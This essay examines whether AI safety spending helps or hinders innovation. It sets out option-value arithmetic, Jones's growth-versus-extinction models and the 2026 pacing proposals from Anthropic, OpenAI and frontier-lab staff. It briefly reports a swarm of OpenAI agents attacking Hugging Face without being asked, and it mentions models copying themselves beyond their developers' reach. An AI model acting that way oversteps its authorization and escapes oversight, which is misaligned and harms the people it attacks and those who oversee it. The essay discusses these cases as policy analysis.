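# Is Safety Investment Pro-Innovation? Precaution, Future Options and the Pace of AI Development

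## What it means to call safety investment pro-innovation

AI safety is the work of making artificial intelligence less likely to cause harm, whether because a person misuses a system or because the system itself goes wrong. This work takes money, staff, computing power and time that a company could instead spend on making its products more capable, so more caution may seem to mean less progress. Some researchers and officials dispute this, arguing that careful work now increases the amount of useful technology people end up with, because some losses are permanent and a society that avoids them keeps more choices. Their opponents answer that caution delays benefits, especially once legislatures write it into law, and that laws are themselves hard to reverse.

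People disagree about whether safety investment is pro-innovation partly because they use the words differently. "Safety" can refer to at least four activities and "innovation" to at least two quantities, and the answer can depend on which ones are meant.

### Four things under one word

A frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable general AI models of its time, can invest in safety without being required to. For example, it can hire people or pay an outside firm to look for dangerous behaviour in a model before release. In September 2026 President Trump asked the leading US companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact, according to the Associated Press (2026), in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting*.

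A safety rule is a binding legal requirement meant to prevent harm. It can be a duty to test, report or hold a licence, or an outright ban. The European Union's AI Act, for example, puts stricter requirements on systems in fields such as employment, healthcare and education (Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues, 2025, *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights*). Some rules slow companies down much more than others. A company can file a report the same week it ships a product, but it has to wait for a licence.

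Government capacity is a state's ability to understand the technology and respond to it, which mostly depends on expert staff and the means to test models. In the United States, a small centre inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) does this work on $10 million a year. That is about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget by the Associated Press's count, and closer to a sixth by the count in Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The centre can test a model, but according to Transformer, nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies has a legal duty to take the results into account. In car safety, by contrast, one US agency crash-tests cars, publishes the data and sets the national standards.

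A pause is a deliberate halt in training or release. Pacing means slowing down without halting, and company heads and the White House disagreed about it in public in September 2026. A developer can pause by choice or under orders. In either case, a pause that engineers spend studying a model's faults differs from one they spend waiting for it to end.

Supporting one of these activities does not commit anyone to supporting another. In *Balancing market innovation incentives and regulation in AI*, the management scholars Bryan and Teodoridis (2024) are wary of restricting AI in advance, and would do so only for harms that are specific, foreseeable and preventable. They also suggest that universities may be better placed than companies to do some safety research, and see a possible use for a standing public body such as the UK's AI Safety Institute. On the other side, Amos Toh, a lawyer at the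 Brennan Center for Justice, told the Associated Press that letting companies police their own models weakens independent checks. Someone who agrees with him can welcome the companies' spending on safety and still want an outsider to do the testing.

It is a mistake to assume that what is true of one safety activity is true of another. Evidence that careful testing improved a company's product would not show that a licensing law would improve the industry. Nor would evidence that regulators once kept nuclear reactor designs from changing show that a company wastes its money when it tests a model.

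### Speed now and the total over the long run

Innovation is no easier to define. The legal scholars Larouche and Yu (2025), in *Between Permission and Protection*, divide it into an invention, its diffusion through society, and a positive impact once people have adopted it. If the impact must be positive, keeping out bad inventions cannot reduce innovation, and the claim that safety helps innovation becomes true, or nearly true, by definition. Eguiluz and colleagues go further, treating innovation as "inherently synonymous with responsible innovation". Defining the word this way settles the question without evidence. A more neutral definition is the arrival and spread of useful new technology. We can then ask how fast it arrives now, or how much arrives in total over several decades.

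These two quantities can favour different choices, as they do for a runner with a sore tendon. Suppose she runs 40 kilometres a week, and a scan in two weeks will show whether the tendon is damaged. If she rests until the scan, she loses 80 kilometres. If she keeps running and the tendon tears, she loses half a year, or 1,040 kilometres. Over the two weeks, she covers more distance by running unless the tendon tears at once. Over the year, she covers more on average by resting if the chance of a tear is above roughly 8% (80 divided by 1,040, ignoring any time lost to treatment).

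If a tear would stop her from ever running again, with twenty years of running still ahead of her, she stands to lose 41,600 kilometres. A risk of about 0.2% is then enough to justify two weeks' rest. This is why so much of the argument about AI is about whether harm would be permanent. But she can also be too cautious. If she takes two weeks off for every twinge, ten times a year, she gives up 800 of her 2,080 annual kilometres, and most of the twinges were probably harmless.

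Something is irreversible if undoing it would be impossible, or unacceptably difficult or expensive. In the AI debate, people apply the word to harms, to the spread of a technology and to rules. Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025), in *Trust, Experience, and Innovation*, quote a warning about harm from Yoshua Bengio and other researchers, who fear "an irreversible loss of human control over autonomous AI systems". The standard reference on the spread of a technology is David Collingridge's dilemma, which is central to the case Eguiluz and colleagues make. Collingridge argued that a technology is easy to change early on, when nobody can foresee the need, and is too deeply embedded to change easily by the time the need is plain. Bryan and Teodoridis use nuclear power as their example of irreversible rules. By 1962 the US Atomic Energy Commission accepted applications only for "proven reactor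 concepts", and the world ended up with a type of reactor that even people at the time did not think the most promising. Both camps therefore appeal to irreversibility, but they disagree about which irreversible outcome to fear more.

Option value is the extra value a choice has because it leaves later choices open while people learn more. The runner's two weeks of rest have option value because of the scan. If there were no scan and rest did nothing for the tendon, resting would only postpone the same gamble. Likewise, any delay in AI development has option value to the extent that people learn something in the meantime and can still act on it.

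### Three routes from safety to innovation

People who call safety investment pro-innovation have at least three mechanisms in mind, and often do not say which.

Safety investment can preserve future options by preventing irreversible losses. A severe enough disaster prevents all the later inventions that depended on what it destroyed, so avoiding it protects total innovation in the long run, even if development slows somewhat. Bryan and Teodoridis cite a theoretical argument by the economists Acemoglu and Lensman that a government may do best to hold AI back in high-risk sectors until its use in safer ones has shown that the harms are unlikely. The argument applies when harms are irreversible and correlated and the government cannot tailor taxes to each industry. On this reasoning, a nuclear plant should not use AI until AI has proved controllable in a less dangerous setting.

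The trust argument is that an accident can turn voters and lawmakers against a whole technology, including the parts that were not at fault. Eguiluz and colleagues give the example of thalidomide, a drug that left over 10,000 babies with severe physical abnormalities and led the US Congress to require rigorous clinical trials of new drugs, even from companies that had never sold thalidomide. Eguiluz and colleagues also cite aviation, where a passenger's odds of a fatal crash were 1 in 25,000 per departure in the US or Canada in 1959, compared with 1 in 29 million in the US or EU in recent years. They credit regulation with both the improvement and the public confidence that came with it. The timing fits, but engines, navigation and pilot training also improved over those decades, so the two figures don't show how much regulation contributed.

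The technical route is the most direct, since some safety work makes a better product. Alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to do what its users intend, matters both to people worried about catastrophe and to programmers who want working code. Bryan and Teodoridis think that companies competing to sell coding assistants may well make their models more controllable without thinking about safety.

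That last example supports the case for safety investment less than it first seems to. If customers already pay for controllable models, companies will supply them without being urged to, and the open question is about safety work that customers don't notice. Some of that work carries what researchers call an alignment tax, the loss of capability, speed or money that comes from making a system behave as intended. Where the tax is large, the technical argument fails and an advocate has to rely on the arguments about options or trust.

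The routes also differ in which activities they support. The technical route gives a developer good reason to spend its own money, but it does little to justify a pause. The options route could in principle justify any of the four activities, provided that the threatened loss is permanent and that people would learn something useful during the delay. The trust route depends heavily on how the least careful company behaves, because the public may not distinguish a company that has an accident from its more cautious rivals.

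### Precaution and permission

The precautionary principle is a family of rules for acting under uncertainty. Its weak form permits action against a possible serious harm before anyone has proven that harm, and its strong form requires such action. Palm and colleagues, who trace the principle's first appearance in policy to a 1972 conference on the environment, quote a strong version in which a person starting something new should think about whether it is safe and "should not go ahead until reasonably convinced it is". Under the weak form, an official who suspects harm can still decide that the drawbacks of acting are too great. Under the strong form, whoever wants to introduce a new technology first has to remove the doubt about its safety.

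Under the opposite policy, permissionless innovation, new technology proceeds by default and society deals with harms as they appear. Palm and colleagues describe a similar idea, the "innovation principle", whose supporters want development to go ahead with as little regulation as possible.

Both attitudes already govern large industries. Larouche and Yu call them the protective and the permissive approach. Their main example of the protective approach is drug law. A company may not sell a new medicine until an authority has approved it, which requires trials that can take many years and cost billions. The authority mainly wants to keep harmful products off the market, so it accepts that it will sometimes delay or block a good one. The digital sector follows the permissive approach, and a company can release a product with no prior examination. The contrast is not absolute, because drug companies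 must also keep watching, after a medicine goes on sale, for side effects that controlled trials missed. Larouche and Yu conclude that neither approach suits AI and look to a third, responsible innovation, which they think the EU is following in its AI Act.

None of this determines how much a developer should spend on safety. A company can firmly support permissionless innovation as government policy and still test its own models for months.

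### "Pro-innovation" in official language

The British government was using the phrase "pro-innovation" about AI regulation by July 2022, and published a white paper titled *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* in March 2023. In it, the minister responsible, Michelle Donelan, made a version of the trust argument: without public trust, consumers and businesses would be nervous about adopting AI, and the country would miss many of the benefits. She also warned that a heavy-handed approach could stifle innovation. The government therefore planned no new legislation at first. It gave existing regulators five principles to apply, including safety and fairness, and promised central teams to monitor risks. In the terms used above, "pro-innovation" meant few new rules and somewhat more government capacity. The white paper also records a complaint from industry that the lack of cross-cutting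 AI regulation was creating uncertainty and holding innovation back, which is evidence against the idea that business always wants less regulation.

In an early critique, *UK's 'pro-innovation approach' to AI regulation won't do*, Sanchez-Graells (2023) argued that the policy was inadequate, particularly for the public sector's own use of digital systems. The UK government used the same "pro-innovation" title for its response to the white paper consultation, in which it presented its new AI Safety Institute.

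At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, the leaders of ten countries and the European Union adopted the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), which describes safety, innovation and inclusivity as "inter-related goals". In it, the leaders also backed the creation of safety institutes and took note of developers' own safety commitments. "Inter-related" was diplomatic wording that a government could sign whether it believed that safety speeds innovation up or that safety slows it down but is still worthwhile.

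The United States was among the signatories. On 3 June 2025 its Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the "pro-innovation, pro-science" Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In the department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". But the department kept the centre's evaluations of cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks.

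Observers disagreed about how much had changed. Carvao (2025) read the new name as a turn away from long-term risk and public accountability, towards speed and competitiveness. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie reported an advocacy group's opposite view that the core mission continued under another name. The group's reading held up well for about a year. In May 2026 Tom's Hardware, in *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, found the centre's main function largely unchanged. The centre had completed more than 40 model assessments, and all five major US developers were giving it early access to their models. But in June, according to Transformer, the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments, which looks much closer to Carvao's reading.

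NIST also removed "safety" from the name of its industry consortium, citing innovation and adoption, according to The National's *US government AI oversight body removes word 'safety' from its name* (2026). By November 2026 the testing centre had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the president's preferred term for AI. The Associated Press reported that month that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing research, though on 24 November it asked for public comment on a draft guide to evaluation, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

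## The case that caution keeps options open

The economic argument for caution goes back to two 1974 papers on irreversible decisions. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a piece of wild land. A planner who leaves a valley alone this year can still flood it for a dam next year, but if she floods it now she can't get the valley back. If she also expects to know more next year about what the valley is worth, leaving it alone has what Arrow and Fisher called quasi-option value. She will miss this value if she simply averages over what she knows today. Claude Henry reached much the same conclusion in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*, which showed that a planner who replaces every uncertain quantity with its average will choose the irreversible project too often. Both results hold even for a planner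 who cares only about the average outcome.

### An example in two periods

Suppose a technology yields a benefit of 10 in each of two periods, but there is a 20% chance that in period two it instead causes harm of 60. Everyone learns whether it will be harmful just before period two, even if no one has deployed it. For simplicity, benefits count equally in both periods.

| Choice | Total if safe (80%) | Total if harmful (20%) | Average |
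|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy now, for good | 20 | −50 | 6 |
| Wait, then deploy only if safe | 10 | 0 | 8 |
| Never deploy | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Deploy now, withdraw if harmful | 20 | 10 | 18 |

Deploying permanently now gives 10 in period one. In period two, the safe case adds 8 on average (80% of 10) and the harmful case subtracts 12 (20% of 60), for a total of 10 + 8 − 12 = 6. Waiting gives nothing in period one, but people then deploy only after good news, so they avoid the loss of 12 and get 0 + 8 = 8.

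A planner who forgot that news was coming would wrongly deploy now. She would correctly value deploying now at 6, but she would value waiting at zero, because she would think her only later choices were to deploy without the news in period two, which is worth 8 − 12 = −4, or not to deploy at all. The 8 that she overlooked is the quasi-option value.

The last row of the table matters at least as much for AI. If people could withdraw the technology on learning that it was harmful, deploying now would be worth 10 + 8 = 18, which is 10 more than waiting. Safety investment that made withdrawal possible would be worth up to 10, as much as a whole period of the technology's benefits, without delaying deployment. Even if withdrawal succeeded only with probability *s*, deploying now would be worth 6 + 12*s*, which is more than waiting is worth when *s* is above one in six.

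Some AI systems are already reversible in this sense. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, but it can't recall one that strangers have downloaded. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic suspended two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks to comply with export controls and then restored access, according to Fortune (2026). The suspension shows that a company can withdraw a model from its customers, but not that it could stop a model that had copied itself elsewhere. Developers now spend money on stronger isolation and monitoring to prevent such copying.

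Waiting is not always the better choice, even when the harm would be permanent. It costs one period's yield and saves the expected harm, which is 20% of 60, or 12. So if the yield is above 12 per period, it pays to deploy now. At a yield of 15, for instance, deploying now gives 15 + 12 − 12 = 15 and waiting gives only 12. In general, if *p* is the chance of harm, *L* the size of the loss and *y* the yield in one period, waiting is better when

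*p* × *L* > *y*.

### When the loss is all later progress

People who make this argument about AI set *L* far above 60, because they have in mind human extinction or a permanent loss of control over AI systems. Either would end later innovation in every field, including those unrelated to AI. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) adopts the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of existential risk, which covers both extinction and the "permanent and drastic destruction" of the potential for a desirable future. As with the runner who might never run again, a small risk is then enough to justify waiting. If everything that comes later is worth 1,000 on the scale of the example, a risk of just over 1% is enough.

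Druzin and colleagues make a legal argument from the same premise. They accept that scientists disagree about how likely AI is to cause extinction, and that most experts who raise the possibility don't claim it is probable. But they regard the precautionary principle as a general principle of international law that applies where delay could have irreversible consequences. They argue that this principle, combined with the right to life, already obliges states to regulate AI.

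One difficulty is that a large enough loss, *L*, can justify almost any precaution. If any risk above zero is enough when the loss is immense, the same reasoning would forbid a great many technologies and provide no criterion for when to stop waiting. An economist would measure the benefits of AI, including the lives it might save, on the same scale as the danger and see which is larger.

### How much risk is growth worth?

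The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, asks under what conditions people should continue the rapid progress of AI and under what conditions they should stop. In the simplest version, AI makes the economy grow much faster but carries a one-time chance, δ, of killing everyone. Let *V*₀ be the value people place on their lives without AI and *V*ᴀ the value they place on their lives with it, if they survive. Developing AI is worthwhile if (1 − δ) × *V*ᴀ is greater than *V*₀, so the highest acceptable risk is

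δ* = 1 − *V*₀ / *V*ᴀ.

The answer then depends on how much better life gets as people grow richer. Economists usually describe this with a number γ, which sets how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks. The wellbeing from consuming an amount *c* is a constant for being alive, plus *c*^(1−γ) / (1−γ). When γ is 1, the formula becomes a logarithm, and each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, however rich people already are. When γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, so even infinite wealth adds only a limited amount.

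The result depends heavily on this assumption. In slides from November, Jones (2025) reports that with logarithmic wellbeing, people would accept up to a 33% chance of extinction in exchange for the growth. With γ at 2 or 3, the cutoff falls to 2% or less. By the formula above, a 33% cutoff means people value life with AI about one and a half times as highly as life without it, while a 2% cutoff means they value it only about 2% more. Jones's explanation is that people who are already well off need more years to enjoy what they have rather than a fourth television.

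But AI might provide those years as well. Jones finds that people would accept a risk of around 25%, even with γ at 3, if growth of 10% a year also brought cures for cancer and heart disease and halved the death rate. A person who would otherwise die of cancer cares about her total chance of dying, whatever the cause. The model therefore also provides a reasonable argument for rapid development, and the case for caution is weaker if AI quickly makes people live longer than if it mostly makes them richer.

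This version also offers only a choice between developing AI and never developing it. The model includes no learning and no option to wait, so it leaves out the value of waiting to learn, which was Arrow, Fisher and Henry's subject. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, a post for effective altruists, adds the possibility of a pause. Its author posted a correction in August 2025 after finding that an error had kept the code from finding the best length of pause. The corrected code favours a pause of some length in at least some cases. The exact numbers from models this sensitive don't deserve much weight.

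### How much to spend on reducing the risk

If safety work can change the probability of disaster, it makes little sense to assume that probability is fixed. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) instead models the chance of catastrophe as δ(*x*), which falls as society's spending on safety, *x*, rises.

He begins with a rough calculation. US policymakers value a life at about $10 million when deciding whether a safety measure is worth its cost. Removing a 1% risk of death is therefore worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per head. If the danger lies within the next two decades, society could spread that sum over twenty years, at about 5% of GDP a year.

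The back-of-the-envelope calculation doesn't account for how well the spending would work. If the spending had removed only half of the risk, it would have been worth half as much, about 2.5% of GDP a year. The full model therefore needs δ(*x*), which relates the risk to the amount spent. In principle, if a life is valued at $10 million, an extra dollar per person is worth spending as long as it lowers everyone's chance of dying by at least one in ten million.

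Jones finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified for most of the scenarios and parameters he tries, even if people place no value on future generations. For the United States that is more than $310 billion a year, and in some scenarios the best figure is above 20% of GDP, according to Stanford GSB (2026), the business school where he teaches. "The right number is way bigger than anything we're spending now," he told the school. In *preventing the terminator scenario*, a summary of the paper for investors, Klement reports that the best amount is 5.9% of GDP a year if spending can remove only a fifth of the risk instead of half, and 29.5% if people also care about their descendants.

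Jones estimates that the United States in effect spent about 4% of GDP, through lost economic activity, to counter a mortality risk of roughly 0.3% during the Covid-19 pandemic. Many experts think the catastrophic risk from AI over the next decade is at least that large. The comparison makes large spending on AI safety look less outlandish, but only if the pandemic response was worth its cost, which people still dispute.

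The weak point is δ(*x*), because nobody has measured how much a billion dollars of alignment research lowers the chance of extinction. If it had no effect, the right amount to spend would be zero. Still, given what people will pay to avoid other risks of death, spending would have to be very ineffective to justify a figure near zero. The result is also only about spending. A society could spend 1% of its GDP on safety research while AI companies carried on at full speed, although in practice safety researchers and product teams compete for some of the same engineers and computing power.

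### What developers and their staff ask for

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk from AI, because researchers could use the time to study current models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) calls the models of 2026 "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how AI goes wrong. He concedes that critics of slowing down had a good objection when they first said that nobody could explain what the time was for. A pause in 2023 made little sense, he writes, because models at the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to much effect, and studying them to understand later dangers would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. In the terms of the two-period example, he believes the news has only recently started to arrive.

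Two things changed Amodei's mind about the pace of AI development. AI systems had begun to do much of the work of building their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, and progress had accelerated sharply since the summer. Then, in July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI programs that carry out tasks on their own, attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, although nobody had asked them to. Amodei admits that no one was hurt and that the damage was minimal. But he worries that in six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That would be terrible, but the world could recover. His case for a permanent loss relies on the further claim that the damage would keep growing as the models improved.

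In the two-period example, people wait to find out whether the technology is dangerous. Amodei wants the time mainly to make it less dangerous, through better alignment, more testing, and interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. In his November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. But safety work has to reduce the risk a lot to be worth the delay. Suppose that in the example nobody learns the truth before period two, but a period of safety work halves the chance of harm from 20% to 10%. Waiting then gives 9 − 6 = 3, which is worse than the 6 from deploying at once. The work would have to bring the risk below about 6% for waiting to be better. As before, a larger *L* makes waiting much easier to justify.

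In September Amodei proposed that independent evaluators work inside each frontier developer with access like an employee's, that companies in democratic countries agree on common standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. He immediately committed Anthropic to accepting such evaluators. He did not propose a pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable.

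Staff at the leading companies had made a more modest request in July, in the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*. According to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down*, 1,134 employees signed it at its launch, and more than 1,200 had signed a day later. They wrote that society "may need the option to buy time", that competition stops any company or country from slowing down alone, and that the tools for slowing the whole frontier don't yet exist. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

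This is almost a pure options argument. In the two-period example, waiting is worth 8 only if people can wait. If they can't, their best choice is to deploy for 6, so a tool that made waiting possible would be worth 2. Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, called it "obviously good" to make sure the option exists. Dean Ball of OpenAI said he did not know whether or when slowing down would be necessary, but that having no plan for how to do it would be negligent. Zvi Mowshowitz collects these comments in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* and thinks the distinction between preparing and acting allowed so many people to sign.

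He also quotes Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who found the letter too soft. Soares doubts that security measures would help once AI systems were improving themselves in earnest, and thinks the way to deal with that danger is to avoid reaching that point. If he is right, extra time is worth much less than the signatories hope, because the security measures they would spend it on wouldn't work.

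OpenAI endorsed the letter and went further on 9 September. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), the company's head of global affairs, called on Congress to pass mandatory national safety requirements, including common testing, independent assessment and incident reporting. They would apply only to the handful of companies that build the most capable models, not to start-ups. He writes that safety "does not stand in the way of progress", but he supports this mostly with the trust argument. His argument about irreversibility concerns the laws themselves. He thinks AI will outgrow the institutions meant to govern it, so the chance to set up durable safeguards will not last and the greater danger is acting too late. On this view, keeping open the option to regulate means legislating before anyone knows exactly which rules are needed.

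OpenAI has a commercial interest in rules that would also bind its rivals, so its support is weak evidence that the rules would be good for innovation. Its statements about its own research are stronger evidence because they are awkward for the company. Shortly before Lehane's post, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no developer had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer" (reported in Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026).

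By the end of November the proposals had become specific. Amodei's sequel sets out principles for a law, including a waiting period after a developer finishes a model much more capable than its last. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, the developer could not use the new model to build its successors for 60 to 90 days, except in safety work, and a qualified agency could extend the period. Anthropic is testing a 14-day version on itself. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reported that the company has also delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January 2027, to improve the model's alignment and the protection of its weights, the numbers a model learns in training.

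### What has to be true

All of these proposals rely on the assumptions of the 1974 argument, including that the harm is irreversible. If it were reversible, people could deploy now and withdraw later, which in the example was worth more than twice as much as waiting. No AI incident so far has been irreversible on the scale that matters here, and OpenAI was able to contain the agents that attacked Hugging Face. It is reasonable to infer that a later incident could be permanent, given how fast the models are improving and how poorly anyone understands them, but nobody can test this directly without risking such an incident.

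Waiting also helps only if people learn the truth in time. If the truth comes out before period two with probability *q*, and people who haven't learned it don't deploy, waiting is worth 8*q*, which is more than 6 only if *q* is above three quarters. Amodei is optimistic about this. One of the letter's signatories at Google DeepMind, who gave his name as Xerxes, was more guarded. He wrote that researchers can test whether an AI behaves well, but not yet whether it will keep behaving well when it matters. Acemoglu and Lensman argue for holding AI back in high-risk sectors, which avoids part of this problem because people can learn from its use in safer ones.

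Finally, people must be able to lift a restriction once the news is good. If there is a chance *r* that it stays in place regardless, waiting is worth only 8 × (1 − *r*), which is less than deploying now when *r* is above one quarter. Legislatures don't always repeal rules that have served their purpose. Recent proposals vary in how easily their restrictions could be lifted. Amodei's waiting period ends on its own unless an agency extends it, and he describes Anthropic's own measures as experiments. OpenAI wants limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, but says in *People must remain in control of the future* that these can evolve as confidence in safety techniques grows. By contrast, a bill from Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders would outlaw superintelligent AI permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Other arguments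 can support a permanent ban, but it does not keep the option of superintelligence open.

The risks of failing the last two requirements compound. If there is a 15% chance that the knowledge comes too late and a separate 15% chance that the restriction outlives its purpose, waiting is worth 8 × 0.85 × 0.85, or about 5.8, slightly less than the value of deploying at once.

If the possible loss is extinction, though, the value of deploying at once falls from 6 to some very large negative number, and holding off is better even if the knowledge never comes. The knowledge and the ability to lift restrictions then determine how much of AI's benefit people ever receive. Without them, caution still protects everything that other fields would have discovered, but it gives up whatever AI would have added.

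## The case that safety rules slow beneficial progress

Opponents of precaution think people underestimate what AI would have added without safety rules, because nobody records benefits that never arrived. Doctors and newspapers report the injuries a medicine causes, but when a patient dies waiting for a drug to be approved, her death certificate lists only the illness. According to an essay in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, the slow approval in the early 1980s of misoprostol, a drug for stomach ulcers, led to up to 15,000 deaths. Few people have heard of misoprostol, but if that estimate is right, the delay may have harmed more people than thalidomide, which changed American drug law.

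This imbalance gives officials a reason to be slow. An official who approves a harmful drug may have to explain the decision to a legislature, while most of the people who suffer from a delay never learn that an earlier approval could have helped them.

The essay makes the same argument about driverless cars. Road crashes killed about 40,000 people in the United States in 2016, and autonomous vehicles might prevent up to 90% of such deaths. In a model from the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, a regulatory delay of 5% leads to 15,500 extra deaths and a delay of 25% to 112,400. These figures rest on the assumptions that the cars will be much safer than human drivers and that regulation is what delays them. A rule causes few extra deaths if engineers need the time anyway, and it saves some lives if a company would otherwise have released the cars before they were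 safe.

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made an extreme version of this argument in 2023, when he wrote that letting people die by preventing an AI that could have saved them was "a form of murder". Fortune (2023) asked in reply whether anyone seriously wanted to slow AI in science and medicine, and what he made of the lives that AI might end. The first question is a weaker reply now, because the proposals of 2026 concern general models, which biologists and programmers both use. A pause would therefore slow some medical research even if nobody intended it to. The effect on patients depends largely on how a rule is designed. Stopping a developer from using a new model to build the next one does less harm to patients than keeping the new model out of hospitals.

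Some effective altruists make a broader argument about growth. Simple economic models predict that AI able to replace human labour would make the economy grow at least ten times as fast. Most new technology would then come from AI, so supporting progress in everything except AI would in practice mean opposing nearly all of it. On this view, pausing AI today is like pausing electricity in 1880. One answer is that a pause in training would leave existing models in use, and businesses are still far from finding all their uses. Another is that a one-year pause would delay the growth by about a year, and only a permanent ban would prevent it altogether.

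### Permissionless innovation and its exceptions

The historical argument for permissionless innovation comes mainly from American communications law. In *Getting AI Innovation Culture Right* (2023), Adam Thierer, a technology policy analyst for the R Street Institute think tank, contrasts communications with computing. He writes that telephone and broadcasting companies spent most of the twentieth century in an "innovation cage" of licences, price controls and equipment rules. New services were illegal until officials allowed them, and the telephone monopoly's customers got only minor improvements, such as a longer cord or a handset in another colour. Computing, in his account, was "born free". Steve Jobs and Bill Gates needed no licence to sell a new computer or program, and the United States came to lead the world in computers and software.

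The contrast is striking, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the law, since chips were also becoming much cheaper in those decades. Fixing problems as they appear also works well when the problems are small enough to fix, and early personal computers were unlikely to hurt anyone.

Its advocates don't want to abolish the law either. Thierer would keep product recalls, consumer protection and lawsuits, and the essay in Communications of the ACM allows for stricter control of "killer robots" and other existential threats. That essay's recommendations partly conflict. It relies on the courts to discipline companies that cause harm, but it would also limit what the courts can do by expanding the immunity of intermediaries, such as social media platforms, from liability for what other people do with their services.

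*Ten Ways the Precautionary Principle Undermines Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), another think tank, argues that precaution leads to slower and more expensive development, less innovation, lower-quality AI, less adoption, less economic growth, fewer options for consumers, higher prices, worse service, fewer social benefits, and weaker competitiveness and national security. Several of these are the same effect at different stages. If development slows, fewer products reach the market, so consumers have less choice and pay more.

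The claim about quality is more independent. Researchers at Mount Sinai Hospital in New York trained a system, Deep Patient, on the records of 700,000 patients. It predicts diseases such as schizophrenia very well, but its developers struggle to explain individual predictions. A law requiring every medical AI's predictions to be explainable would keep doctors from using Deep Patient, even though they can check its accuracy by seeing who falls ill. ITIF also objects to a 2013 law in Washington, D.C., that requires a licensed driver in the front seat of an autonomous vehicle. It concedes that the law may have been reasonable for the cars of the time. But the law also prevents disabled people who can't drive from riding alone, and will still do so when the cars no longer need a driver.

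ITIF accepts precaution for nuclear power because a mistake there could be catastrophic, so its case against precaution in AI depends on AI being less dangerous. In 2019 it was confident that AI was. It dismissed Elon Musk's warnings as "nonsense" and quoted a robotics executive who thought a scientist was as likely to build Skynet, the hostile AI in the *Terminator* films, as someone was to accidentally build the space station from Legos. That comparison looks much weaker now that OpenAI's agents have attacked Hugging Face unprompted.

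Most of ITIF's examples are laws about particular uses of AI. San Francisco charged more than $1,400 in application and permit extension fees for a single delivery robot. Someone can think those fees are excessive and still want the government to test a model that can break into computers. A company also doesn't need a permit to test its own model. Voluntary testing can make development slower and more expensive, but the company can stop when a test is no longer useful, and its rivals don't have to run the same one.

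Critics also object to how advocates of permissionless innovation describe their opponents. Emotional AI's *Hostile Discourse in AI Governing Philosophies*, which introduces a white paper by Gilad Rosner and Vian Bakir, complains that some policymakers present precaution as "tantamount to luddism". The complaint is fair when someone only wants to delay a product until its maker has tested it, but less fair when a city bans driverless cars to protect jobs, as Chicago lawmakers proposed in 2016.

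### How much safety a year must buy

If delay has a real cost, it has to reduce the risk by enough to be worth it. A short calculation gives the minimum. Suppose the future is worth 1 if AI arrives now and goes well, and nothing if there is a catastrophe. Let *p* be the chance of catastrophe without a delay, and let *r* be the fraction of the future's value that people lose if AI arrives a year later. Going ahead is then worth 1 − *p* on average. If a year's delay lowers the chance of catastrophe by *d*, waiting is worth (1 − *p* + *d*) × (1 − *r*). Waiting is better when

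*d* > (1 − *p*) × *r* / (1 − *r*).

With *r* at 2% and *p* at 10%, the right-hand side is 0.9 × 0.02 / 0.98, or about 1.8 percentage points. A year of safety work would have to bring a 10% risk down to roughly 8.2%. The answer moves almost in proportion to *r*:

| Value lost through a year's delay (*r*) | Cut in risk needed when *p* is 10% |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.009 points |
| 0.1% | 0.09 points |
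| 1% | 0.9 points |
| 2% | 1.8 points |
| 5% | 4.7 points |
| 10% | 10 points |

In the last row, the delay has to remove the whole risk, as it does whenever *r* equals *p*. If *r* is larger, no amount of safety work can justify the delay. Someone who thinks the chance of catastrophe is 1% and that a year's delay would lose 2% of the future should go ahead.

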